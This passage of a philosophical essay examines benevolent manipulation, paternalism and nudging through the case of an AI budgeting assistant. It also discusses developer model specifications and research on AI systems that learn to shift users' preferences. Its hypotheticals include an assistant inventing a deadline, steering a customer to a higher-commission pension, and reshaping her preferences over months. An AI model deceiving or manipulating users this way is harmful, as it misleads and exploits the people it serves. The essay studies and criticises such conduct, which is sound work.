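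Her gain could have been luck. For a harder case, suppose the company built the assistant to benefit her. It has worked out that *w* is 0.4, it knows she has put off starting a pension for years, and it invents the deadline because it expects nothing else will get her to sign. If this is manipulation, it is benevolent manipulation.

### Paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives three conditions for treating someone paternalistically: you interfere with her liberty or autonomy, you do so without her consent, and you do so only because you believe it will improve her welfare or promote her interests or values. Lying is one of the entry's clear cases of interference. The company's false deadline therefore meets all three conditions if the company wanted only Ana's good. If it also wanted a commission, the deadline fails the third condition, even though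 Ana would have read the same message and bought the same pension.

Paternalism and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. Seat belt laws are paternalistic but involve no concealment. A con man manipulates people without intending to help them.

The entry also distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere with people's means when those means would defeat the people's own ends, from strong paternalists, who also override the ends. Hurrying Ana is weak paternalism, since by her own weights she is losing money through delay. Tricking a customer whose *w* is 0.7 into the same pension would be strong paternalism. She loses 60 by her own weights, so the company would have to think she is wrong to care so much about the present.

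A soft paternalist is more cautious than either. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he still wanted to. Soft paternalism gives people time to think, which an invented deadline takes away, so a soft paternalist who worried about Ana's pension would be more likely to add a cooling-off period.

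### Nudges and the standard "as judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed a form of paternalism that compels nobody, which they called libertarian paternalism. Its tool is the nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that makes people more likely to choose well without removing any option or adding much to its cost. An employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, or set next year's default contribution at last year's amount instead of zero. A school cafeteria can put the healthy food at eye level. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wonders why anyone should call this paternalism, since people also help others to choose well by giving them information and good arguments, and nobody objects to that.)

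To keep planners from imposing their own tastes, Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In the pension example, the planner therefore has to use each person's own *w*. The gain from the low-fee pension is 500(1 − *w*) − 300*w*, or 500 − 800*w*, which is positive when *w* is below 0.625. Suppose a firm has 700 employees with a *w* of 0.4 and 300 with a *w* of 0.7. If it enrols everyone and nobody opts out, the first group gains 126,000 in total and the second loses 18,000. The default meets the standard for the first group but not for the second, unless those employees notice and opt out.

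The standard helps protect people from planners who would impose their own preferences, but it only concerns outcomes. Ana's deadline meets it because the 180 comes from her own weights, and hypnosis that led her to the same pension would meet it too. According to the entry on paternalism, defenders of nudging reject subliminal messages because such messages aren't transparent and would stop working if anyone advocated them in public. The same reasoning excludes the deadline, which wouldn't hurry anyone who knew it was invented. Many nudges keep more of their effect when people learn about them. But this reasoning is about method, so the welfare standard plays no part in excluding the beneficial lie.

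### The argument that some steering is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often point out that every choice has to be presented somehow. A surgeon must give the risk of an operation as a survival rate or a death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager must put something at eye level. They ask how it can be manipulative to choose the helpful kind of influence if some influence is inevitable.

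The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will arrive late. The fact that Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

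The story shows that an influence can be inevitable without being innocent. It doesn't show that helpful nudges are wrong, because Jones was also trying to harm his rival. A closer comparison to a helpful nudge would be a passenger who sees a stranger dozing at the stop he had asked about and shoves him towards the door. We might still prefer that she had spoken to him, but her act is much less objectionable than Jones's.

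The argument that some influence is inevitable can excuse the order of a list, and perhaps a default, but not fabricated facts. A budgeting assistant has to list one of two pensions first and phrase the fees somehow, but it doesn't have to invent a midnight deadline for the offer.

Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, raises a different problem, which concerns the defence that a nudge merely replaces the influences already acting on a choice with others of a similar kind. Douglas argues that if this makes nudges harmless, it also makes a neurochemical intervention that most of us would think wrong harmless. The argument might be that breakfast alters brain chemistry too, so a planner who slipped a drug into the coffee could say that he had only substituted one chemical influence for another. Either the drug is acceptable or substitution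 is a weak defence, and the second conclusion is far easier to accept.

### Which nudges each view counts as manipulation

Nudges work in such different ways that a single verdict on all of them is unlikely to be right. The table compares four kinds of nudge with the invented deadline, in cases where each one benefits the person. "Interests" stands for the view that manipulation requires harm to the person's interests, and "autonomy" for the view that it requires harm to their autonomy.

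| Beneficial influence | Interests | Autonomy | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information, such as fees shown in pounds | No | No, unless the selection misleads her | Noggle (1996) and Gorin: no. Klenk: depends on motive |
| Default, such as automatic enrolment | No | Yes, if she doesn't realise that she had a choice | Noggle: no. Klenk: yes, if the designer relies on inertia and doesn't care whether she sees a reason |
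| Framing, such as "90% survive" | No | Yes, if the other wording would have reversed her choice | Noggle: only if the surgeon thinks it distorts her view of the risk. Klenk: yes, if the surgeon picked it only because it works |
| Emotional appeal, such as a picture of a diseased lung | No | Yes, if fear stops her considering anything else | Noggle: no, if the influencer thinks the fear is proportionate. Klenk: depends on motive |
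| Invented deadline | No | Yes | Yes |

Barnhill's "typically" could change the last "no" in the interests column to a "yes". It would be much harder to use the same hedge against automatic enrolment, because people who stay in a sensible default usually do well.

Even accurate information can steer people. According to the entry on manipulation, nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose by health rather than taste because taste isn't printed on the packet. Few people would call that manipulation. The charge is more plausible when someone selects facts to mislead, as when an assistant comparing two funds lists the fees of one and only the returns of the other.

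Framing is the hardest kind of influence to classify. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to agree to an operation with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate, although the figures mean the same thing. A patient whose answer depends on the wording isn't deciding on the merits of the operation. But that would be true whichever wording the surgeon used, so it is unclear whether the surgeon took any control away from her. The case for calling this manipulation is stronger if the surgeon could have given both figures but left one out to get her to agree.

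In a 1986 account of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who puts emotional pressure on a patient by letting her know that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug she needs. She isn't convinced, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. They call this manipulation, even though the drug is good for her and she knows what he is doing.

*If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (Douglas 2022) describes two general defences of nudges. Andreas Schmidt denies that nudges harness irrational processes or subvert people's rationality, and Neil Levy denies that they fail to give reasons. A default, for instance, can work as a recommendation, and following a recommendation from someone who knows more than you is often sensible. Douglas replies that these defences would also apply to some brain interventions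 performed without consent.

Interpreting defaults as recommendations does seem right in some cases, but it makes whoever sets the default responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. If employees stay in the low-fee pension because they assume the firm chose it with people like them in mind, but the firm chose it for a rebate, then the firm has misled them even though it said nothing.

*Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) proposes two conditions for non-manipulative influence, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, instead of sorting influence by mechanism. It also allows manipulation to come in degrees, so a nudge can be slightly manipulative. That seems a fair description of the surgeon who mentions the survival rate first.

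### Renzo's argument and the replies to it

On Renzo's account, a manipulator uses another person's ability to act on reasons as a means to his own ends. Benevolent manipulation looks like a counterexample, because the company in the altered case serves Ana's ends. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo answers that someone who manipulates you so that you reach your own goal still hasn't treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes, and that end is for you to reach your goal.

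The answer depends on the word "imposing". A doctor who openly argues for a treatment has the patient's recovery as an end, but she imposes nothing, because the patient can weigh the argument and say no. So having an end for someone else isn't objectionable in itself. The company, however, made sure of Ana's signature in a way that didn't depend on her agreement. Renzo's argument is best read as a point about method, and it then applies to the low-fee deadline without requiring that Ana was worse off.

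Suppose instead that Ana tells the assistant in January that she keeps putting off signing, and asks it to frighten her into doing so by June, with false deadlines if necessary. In May it invents a deadline, and she believes it. She has the same false belief as in the original case and feels the same hurry. But she chose the end and authorised the means, so the company hasn't imposed anything on her, and the second condition for paternalism fails as well. Many people would say that this assistant did nothing wrong, and some would doubt that it manipulated her. If they are right, much of what troubles us about the original case is that Ana hadn't given permission.

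Other philosophers accept that some nudges are manipulative but think these can sometimes be justified. The entry on manipulation lists T. M. Wilkinson, Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, and Sunstein among them. The entry on paternalism gives three ways to justify interfering with a person for her own good. One is that the benefits outweigh the costs. Another is that a small loss of autonomy now can protect more of it later, which resembles what people say in defence of Irving's lie to Tonya.

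The third route is to consider what we would all agree to if we were well informed and suitably motivated. We know that we give too little weight to the future, so we might agree to a law that makes us wear seat belts. This reasoning works rather well for automatic enrolment but badly for invented deadlines. People who had agreed to a policy of false deadlines would stop believing the true ones and miss offers that really were about to close.

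The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how we influence people. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as withholding helpful advice or making no effort to stop a drunken guest from driving home. Avoiding manipulation therefore doesn't require us to leave each other alone. An assistant that saw Ana put off her pension for ten years and never mentioned it would not be manipulative, but it would not be a good assistant either.

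### What changes when the nudger is an AI system

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that persuasion aimed at better health or learning may still use manipulative means. This was already true of persuasion by parents and doctors. An AI system differs from them in how much information it has about each person, how often it can try to persuade them, and whose interests it was built to serve.

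Personalization can make a nudge better by Thaler and Sunstein's standard. When the firm enrolled everyone, 300 employees lost 60 each, and an assistant that knew each person's *w* could have enrolled only the 700 who gained. But Ana's tendency to put things off is also what a salesman would most like to know about her. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) notes that digital manipulation can exploit information about individual vulnerabilities, and adds that having the final say over whether to use an AI system's output doesn't by itself give a person control over the resulting action.

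Repetition weakens the defence that a nudge is easy to resist, because someone who can easily ignore each message may still be unlikely to ignore them all. Suppose a daily prompt has a 5% chance of getting Ana to sign each day, and that signing is hard to undo. If the assistant sends it for 60 days and the daily chances are independent, the probability that she signs is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

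The company's own interests matter even when the customer gains. Take a customer who cares a great deal about later income, with *w* = 0.2. The high-fee pension gives her 80 − 60 = +20, and the low-fee pension gives her 400 − 60 = +340. An assistant that earns more commission on the high-fee pension can steer her to it and truthfully report that, by her own judgment, she is better off than she was with no pension. But she is 320 worse off than she would have been with the low-fee pension. A test of whether influence is for her own good must therefore compare her outcome with the best option the assistant could have offered, or a self-interested developer will easily pass it.

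The company may not have intended any of this. The entry on manipulation describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even if the target is a worthy one. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for people's long-term well-being, because models trained mainly to please the user in the next turn will serve it poorly. That criticism is fair, but a reward for good outcomes has to come with limits on method. An assistant rewarded for the size of its users' pensions, for example, would have an incentive to invent deadlines if that increased saving.

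*Position* recognises part of the difficulty, noting that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and that many assistants avoid the problem by doing whatever the user asks unless a safety rule intervenes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who would have the standing to define a flourishing life for such a system's users, and who would be accountable if it failed some groups. A model that favours one view pushes everyone who uses it in the same direction, whereas an uncle with firm views on pensions affects only one family.

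*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which concerns chatbots that support patients in the European Union, tries to distinguish acceptable nudges from manipulative ones by pairing examples of each under six principles. "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" is an acceptable nudge, but telling a patient that she is failing her family by skipping exercises is manipulation. Inventing a statistic about how few patients skip them is also manipulation, as is promising that a medicine will ensure she never has another stroke. All these messages promote the patient's recovery, so the distinction clearly doesn't depend on harm to her health.

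Most of the examples are persuasive, but the table is too strict in listing "You should do your exercises now" as manipulation when it comes without an explanation. The instruction is brusque, but it contains no falsehood or threat, and the patient could ask about anything it leaves out. Noggle would not count it as manipulation, and an autonomy theorist would have to show that it stopped her from thinking.

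The table also presents its manipulative messages as grounds for exclusion under the EU's AI Act, which may be an overstatement. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that manipulation is a legal wrong only if someone can prove harm, and the European Commission's guidance allows a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. An invented statistic that gets a patient to do useful exercises might be lawful for the same reason.

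An AI system can also steer people towards accurate beliefs, as the experiment on conspiracy theories showed. But a fall in false belief doesn't by itself show whether the conversations were manipulative, since a system that invented its evidence could produce the same fall. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) favours systems that ask people good questions over systems that nudge them towards answers chosen in advance. This would help in some cases, but questions can steer people as well as statements can. For example, "Have you thought about how your children will manage?" nudges a person fairly strongly.

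### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

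OpenAI's updated Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. The model should still consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think again. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, it can mention that they might regret it. But it must not act as though the user had already made a choice that it only expects them to make.

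That sentence rules out the company's best excuse in the altered case, that Ana would thank it later. Under the Spec, a budgeting assistant could remind her that she has meant for years to start a pension and ask what is stopping her, but it could not act on a prediction that she would be grateful. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people when they are being foolish and letting them be foolish anyway.

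*Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains why good intentions are not enough. It says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. An earlier version of the Model Spec, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda.

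Mowshowitz's main complaint about the update is that the reasons in many of its new examples all support the same answer, so a model can't learn from them what to do when reasons conflict. The angry email may have this problem, since a quick reminder is hardly a burden. It would be more useful to know how often the assistant may bring up the pension after Ana has ignored it twice.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* says that the company generally favours cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules. The company thinks strict rules make most sense where errors are severe or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Lawfare counts at least fourteen competing values in the document, listed in no particular order, including individual wellbeing and people's autonomy and right to self-determination. Claude has to weigh these values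 against each other when they conflict. Mowshowitz reports in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution also warns against being needlessly preachy or paternalistic.

The constitution leaves Claude much less to weigh when honesty is at stake. It instructs Claude not to tell even white lies, and not to persuade people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. Although the two companies differ over rules and judgment, neither document would permit the invented deadline, however good the pension. Both companies have in effect adopted a process standard for their own models, while the law still uses harm as its test.

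### What would settle the point

Part of the disagreement is about how people use the word "manipulation", and a survey could help with that. The entry on manipulation says that most people find it implausible that manipulating someone for her own good is never even slightly wrong, but this is a philosopher's impression of other people's intuitions. A better test would give some people the deadline story with a gain of 180, others the same story with a loss of 60, and others the two open sales. If people say that the assistant manipulated Ana about as often in the gain version as in the loss version, then harm to interests is not part of what they mean by the word.

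The survey would also need to ask what respondents think of pensions. Sarah Skwire has criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for suspecting manipulation wherever consumers, often poorer than themselves, make purchases that the two economists consider irrational. If she is right, people who approve of a choice may be slow to notice the manipulation behind it. Respondents would excuse the low-fee deadline because they like low-fee pensions, and their answers would tell us little about whether the deadline is manipulative.

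No survey can show whether benevolent manipulation is ever justified. The most important question is whether an honest method would have worked. Suppose that, out of 1,000 procrastinators like Ana, an invented deadline gets 400 to sign, and a plain reminder of what they said they wanted gets 380. The lie has then produced 20 extra pensions, worth 3,600, and hardly anybody would defend deceiving 1,000 people to get them. If the reminder gets only 50 to sign, the lie produces 350 extra pensions, worth 63,000 to the customers. Sunstein's welfarist would then have a serious reason to permit it, provided that the company knows and cares what is good for them, but Renzo would object as much as before.

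## How to judge harm when the influence changes what the person wants

Every calculation of Ana's gain so far has held her weights fixed. Suppose instead that she starts out caring a good deal about the present, with *w* = 0.7, and that the assistant invents no deadline. For six months it tells her about retired people who ran out of money, asks how she pictures herself at eighty, and praises her whenever she puts off a purchase. By the end, her *w* has fallen to 0.4. She buys the low-fee pension and is glad she did.

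The pension is worth 500 − 800*w* to her, so she has lost 60 by her old weights and gained 180 by her new ones. Anyone who thinks manipulation must damage the target's interests has to decide which weights count before saying whether the assistant harmed her. The influence also created the approval that seems to excuse it. The high-fee pension is worth 100 − 400*w*, which is positive once *w* falls below 0.25, so a company that earns more commission on it could keep supplying stories until even that product counted as a gain by her new weights.

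### Judging by what she wanted before

The assistant left Ana 60 worse off, judged by her earlier preferences. This standard is attractive because an influence can't change preferences recorded before it began.

Education is the best counterexample to judging harm by a person's earlier preferences. Suppose a student takes a music course because it fits her timetable, and ends up caring about music more than about anything she gave up for it. She wasted her time if we judge by her earlier preferences. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) describes a man called Jonathan who likes talking on the phone while he drives. Vivid warnings put him off, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

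A defender can say that Jonathan always wanted to stay alive and that the warnings only showed him what his calls were risking, so his earlier self, once informed, would approve. That seems right about Jonathan, but it doesn't help with the student, because she acquired a taste rather than learning a fact that her earlier self would have accepted as a reason.

Sometimes nobody could have informed the earlier self. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what it is like, which you couldn't have known without having it, and also changes your core preferences or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. If music is transformative for the student, her earlier preferences were partly a guess.

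### Judging by what she wants afterwards

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, "as judged by themselves", is usually applied after the event. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) interprets it as asking whether the person would be glad of the nudge afterwards if she had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought. Ana would be glad of it, by 180.

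Pettigrew's counterexample is a man who prefers to stay childless but would love being a parent if he became one. A government that nudged him into adopting would pass the test, because he would be devoted to the child by the time anyone asked him. Yet it would have pushed him towards a goal he didn't have, knowing that the push would give him that goal. Sunstein himself acknowledges this worry, quoting the last line of Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother.

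Addiction is harder to classify. Suppose an app turns an occasional gambler into a devoted one, and he says he has never been happier. The test disqualifies his approval if the craving counts as an irrational habit of thought, but then somebody has to decide which desires are irrational. Pettigrew shows how hard this is with the example of a nudge that would raise your monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. If you care very little about your retired self, whether you would approve in the idealised situation depends on whether caring so little is irrational, and experts on rationality disagree about that. He thinks we should nearly always use the person's own view of rationality, not the nudger's. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that a standard of "purified" preferences conflicts with the finding that people have no stable ranking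 of their options to purify.

Every option can also pass the test. In one of Sunstein's cases, an employer enrols Mary in a cheap, basic health plan and she prefers it. Had the employer enrolled her in an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have preferred that. Similarly, if Ana is left at 0.7 with no pension, she will say, correctly by her own weights, that she has avoided a loss of 60. After six months of influence, she will say that she has gained 180. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the criterion is "indeterminate" for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think a direct inquiry into welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

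Sunstein replies that the test still rules out some nudges. If an employer rearranges the cafeteria to promote salad and the staff hate the salad, the nudge fails the test. This constrains the employer, who can't do much about people's taste in salad, but it constrains an influencer who is good at changing tastes much less.

### Requiring both to agree

An obvious fix is to judge the outcome by what the person wants both before and after the influence. The assistant's campaign fails this test because Ana at 0.7 would object. A similar campaign that moved a customer from 0.6 to 0.4 would pass, since the pension is worth +20 to him by his old weights and +180 by his new ones.

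This blocks the music course, at least for a student who would have refused it, but it also allows some changes that it shouldn't. Pettigrew describes another prospective parent, who highly values both life with a child and life without one, and slightly prefers the first. If he adopts, he will come to value his life very little, though he will value the childless alternative even less. He favours adopting beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, but he would have been better off staying as he was. An assistant could do something similar to the customer who moved from 0.6 to 0.4. If its stories left him too anxious about old age to enjoy anything, he would be even more determined to keep his pension.

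### Weighting past and future selves

Pettigrew's solution treats a person as something like a committee of past, present and future selves. Each self has *local utilities*, which measure how much it values a whole possible life. The person should decide by *global utilities*, which are weighted averages of the local ones. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge.

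In his example, the reluctant parent values the childless life at 12 and the parental life at 8, but would value the parental life at 128 if he adopted. Suppose that beforehand he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. The parental life then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and the childless life scores 12. The unhappy parent values the parental life at 128 before and 12 after, so with the same weights it scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying childless. The test correctly blocks the second nudge, but it allows the first, which was the original counterexample. Readers who still think the government should not have nudged the reluctant parent will count that against the test.

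With the same weights, Ana's pension comes out at ¾ × (−60) + ¼ × 180 = 0, exactly at the threshold. Now suppose the assistant lowers her *w* further, to 0.1. The pension is then worth +420 to her later self, and the total rises to −45 + 105 = +60. So a drastic change can pass the test when a moderate one only reaches the threshold. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, and Ana could block the drastic change by cutting that self's weight from a quarter to below an eighth, but he doesn't require her to do so.

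Many people have never thought about such weights, so there may be nothing for a nudger to discover. In that case, Pettigrew would let a government nudge someone only if it had strong evidence that the person would, after thinking about it, set weights that favoured the nudge. His reason is that a body with great power over people's lives shouldn't choose their ends for them, and this applies to companies as well.

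### Preferences about preferences

Ana may already have had a view about her own *w*, which would be a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. Such desires seem common. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control problem, large or small. If a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, his wish gives us a reason to side with his later, smoke-free self, and that reason doesn't depend on what the later self will say.

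Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, build a test on this idea. They separate three things that a recommender system, such as the software that chooses your next video, would need to know:

- whether you like having the preference you have (a guilty pleasure is one you would rather not enjoy);
- how you want your preferences to develop (one of the two dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them);
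- what you are willing to have change them.

The last item comes from an earlier paper, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which Ashton and Franklin wrote with Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong. This item matters most for Ana. She might want to care more about her old age and be happy to hear from retired people, yet object to an assistant that trains her with praise. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that can predict how a recommendation will change someone should ask them first, much as a film's rating warns viewers before they watch.

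They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, because a system could tamper with these preferences too. The economist David George argued in 2001 that this is less of a problem than it seems, since most influences change what people want without changing what they want to want. As long as the two don't change together, we can judge what people want by what they want to want. That is plausible for an advertisement for crisps, but less so for six months of conversation about what kind of person Ana would like to be.

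It also matters who asks people what they want. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But they point out that a platform's interests often conflict with the answers. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change*, recommender companies have largely moved away from users' stated ratings because clicks predict behaviour better.

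### Contentment with deprivation

All these standards start from what somebody wants at one time or another, and people can learn to want very little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unintentionally trim them to fit what they can get, like the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme reached them. Their earlier preferences gave no grounds for objecting to it. If someone had soothed them instead of informing them, their later preferences would have given none either. Asking a woman what she wants to want may not help, because if she has learned that good wives don't complain, she may even be proud of wanting so little.

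Nussbaum's answer is a list of things, such as bodily health, that people should be able to have whether or not they have learned to want them. If such a list included security in old age, the pension would benefit Ana whatever her *w*, so the assistant's campaign would have done her good.

But present spending presumably belongs on the list too, in some form. We can then use the list to judge whether the pension is good for Ana only if we have a rate of exchange between spending now and income later, which is what *w* was. If she is a dancer who expects her best years to be over at thirty-five, a rate of 0.7 may suit her life very well. An independent standard is most convincing about needs like clean water, where hardly any sensible rate would change the answer. How a reasonably comfortable person should divide her money between two halves of her life depends much more on the rate, so the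 standard is least convincing there.

### When an AI system can change the preferences it serves

The same difficulty affects how developers train AI systems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender trained for long-term results has an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They propose limiting the recommender to "safe shifts", such as the changes users would have undergone without it. Ashton and Franklin object that this would also prevent changes users welcome.

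Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out the general problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The standard model of an AI agent's task, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that scores each step. They add *cognitive states*, written θ, which cover whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of behaving is best according to every θ that the AI could bring about.

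In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at +10 a step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown more at +100. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, converting him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, and leaving him alone totals 30. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, at 20 compared with 0.

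Ana's case has the same pattern. If the assistant signs her up in year one and her weights change after that, the first year scores −60 and each later year scores +180, so changing her yields a net gain from the second year on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them: if the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives, but it also leaves out delayed harms, such as users' later disillusionment with clickbait that pleases them now.

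They compare eight criteria for what the system should maximise. Besides Bob, the table uses their example of Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate a poet's life.

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob, because later approval repays the early objection |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
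| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in the starting preferences, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve beyond that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with any influence on θ forbidden | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
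| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One θ that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every θ the system could bring about must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

Real systems resemble some of the worse rows in the table. A recommender that learns from clicks is rewarded for giving users whatever they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers comes close to using final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

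The last criterion in the table is a stricter version of asking both before and after. It ensures that no version of the person ends up worse off than if the system hadn't existed. But it becomes more restrictive as the system becomes more powerful, because an action must be acceptable to the person in every state of mind the system could produce, so a very persuasive assistant might have to do nothing. For example, the customer who moved from 0.6 to 0.4 would be allowed his pension only if the assistant couldn't move anyone like him to 0.7.

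One could defend real-time reward by saying that Bob's numbers are wrong. If conversion is so terrible, his natural self should score it at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own score, and the two selves could keep raising their scores forever. Adding up scores from different selves, as Pettigrew also does, assumes a common scale, and nobody has shown how to find one.

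Their most telling argument uses a second story, in which Diana is slumped on the couch with her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once it does, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her every time. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but no formula based only on the numbers can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, though they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. The missing information is fairly easy to name, however: whether the new beliefs are true, whether exercise is good for Diana, and how each system brought about the change.

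Some of these researchers have since moved away from preferences as the standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. For a pension adviser, that might mean a duty not to cultivate customers' tastes for the products it sells. With such a duty, we could judge the conduct in Ana's case without choosing between −60 and +180, but we still wouldn't know whether she was harmed.

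### Whether the autonomy condition avoids the problem

Defining manipulation by damage to autonomy seems to work better here. If the assistant made up the retired people, or kept Ana too frightened to think, it took away some of her control over the decision, and we can say so without knowing which *w* is right.

The same problem arises for any version of the condition that depends on whether Ana's values are her own. Ana endorses 0.4 on reflection, but six months earlier she would have endorsed 0.7. Pettigrew's reluctant parent likewise endorses his new ends after the nudge, so Pettigrew concludes that a trespass on autonomy in that sense can't be what makes the nudge wrong. We could also require Ana to endorse how she acquired her new weights, but she might do so out of gratitude. If we require the earlier self's endorsement instead, the music student's love of music may not count as her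 own. We still have to choose between earlier and later preferences, now to decide which values are authentic rather than what is good for the person.

A condition about control over the choice does better, because it lets us examine the reasons the assistant gave Ana. Suppose it has 500 true stories about retired people and tells her only the 60 frightening ones. She forms a false picture of old age, which she would reconsider if she saw the rest. This reduces her control over the choice, whatever weight she ought to give the future. If the assistant had shown her a fair sample and she had still moved to 0.4, the autonomy theorist would not object, even though she loses 60 by her old weights. Most people would accept that, since it is roughly how anyone changes their mind about money.

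The praise is harder to judge. It contained nothing false and left her free to think, but after six months of it she wanted different things. To decide whether it reduced her control, we would need to know whether it helped her become someone she was already trying to be, which is again a question about which values are hers. The best evidence is probably what she would have said in January if the assistant had told her its plan and asked whether she minded. Her answer could be mistaken, since Ana could be as wrong about herself in January as in July. But if she had said no and the assistant had carried on, her gratitude in July would do little to justify the praise.

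## Measuring damage to interests without knowing all of a person's values

Now suppose that Ana's weights stay the same all year. Judging whether the assistant harmed her still requires finding out what they are, and she has probably never put numbers on them herself. Using a single weight *w* also makes the task look easier than it is, because a real customer cares about her health, her family, her free time and many other things besides money now and money later.

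### Counterfactual harm

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a quantity that a computer can calculate. For a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

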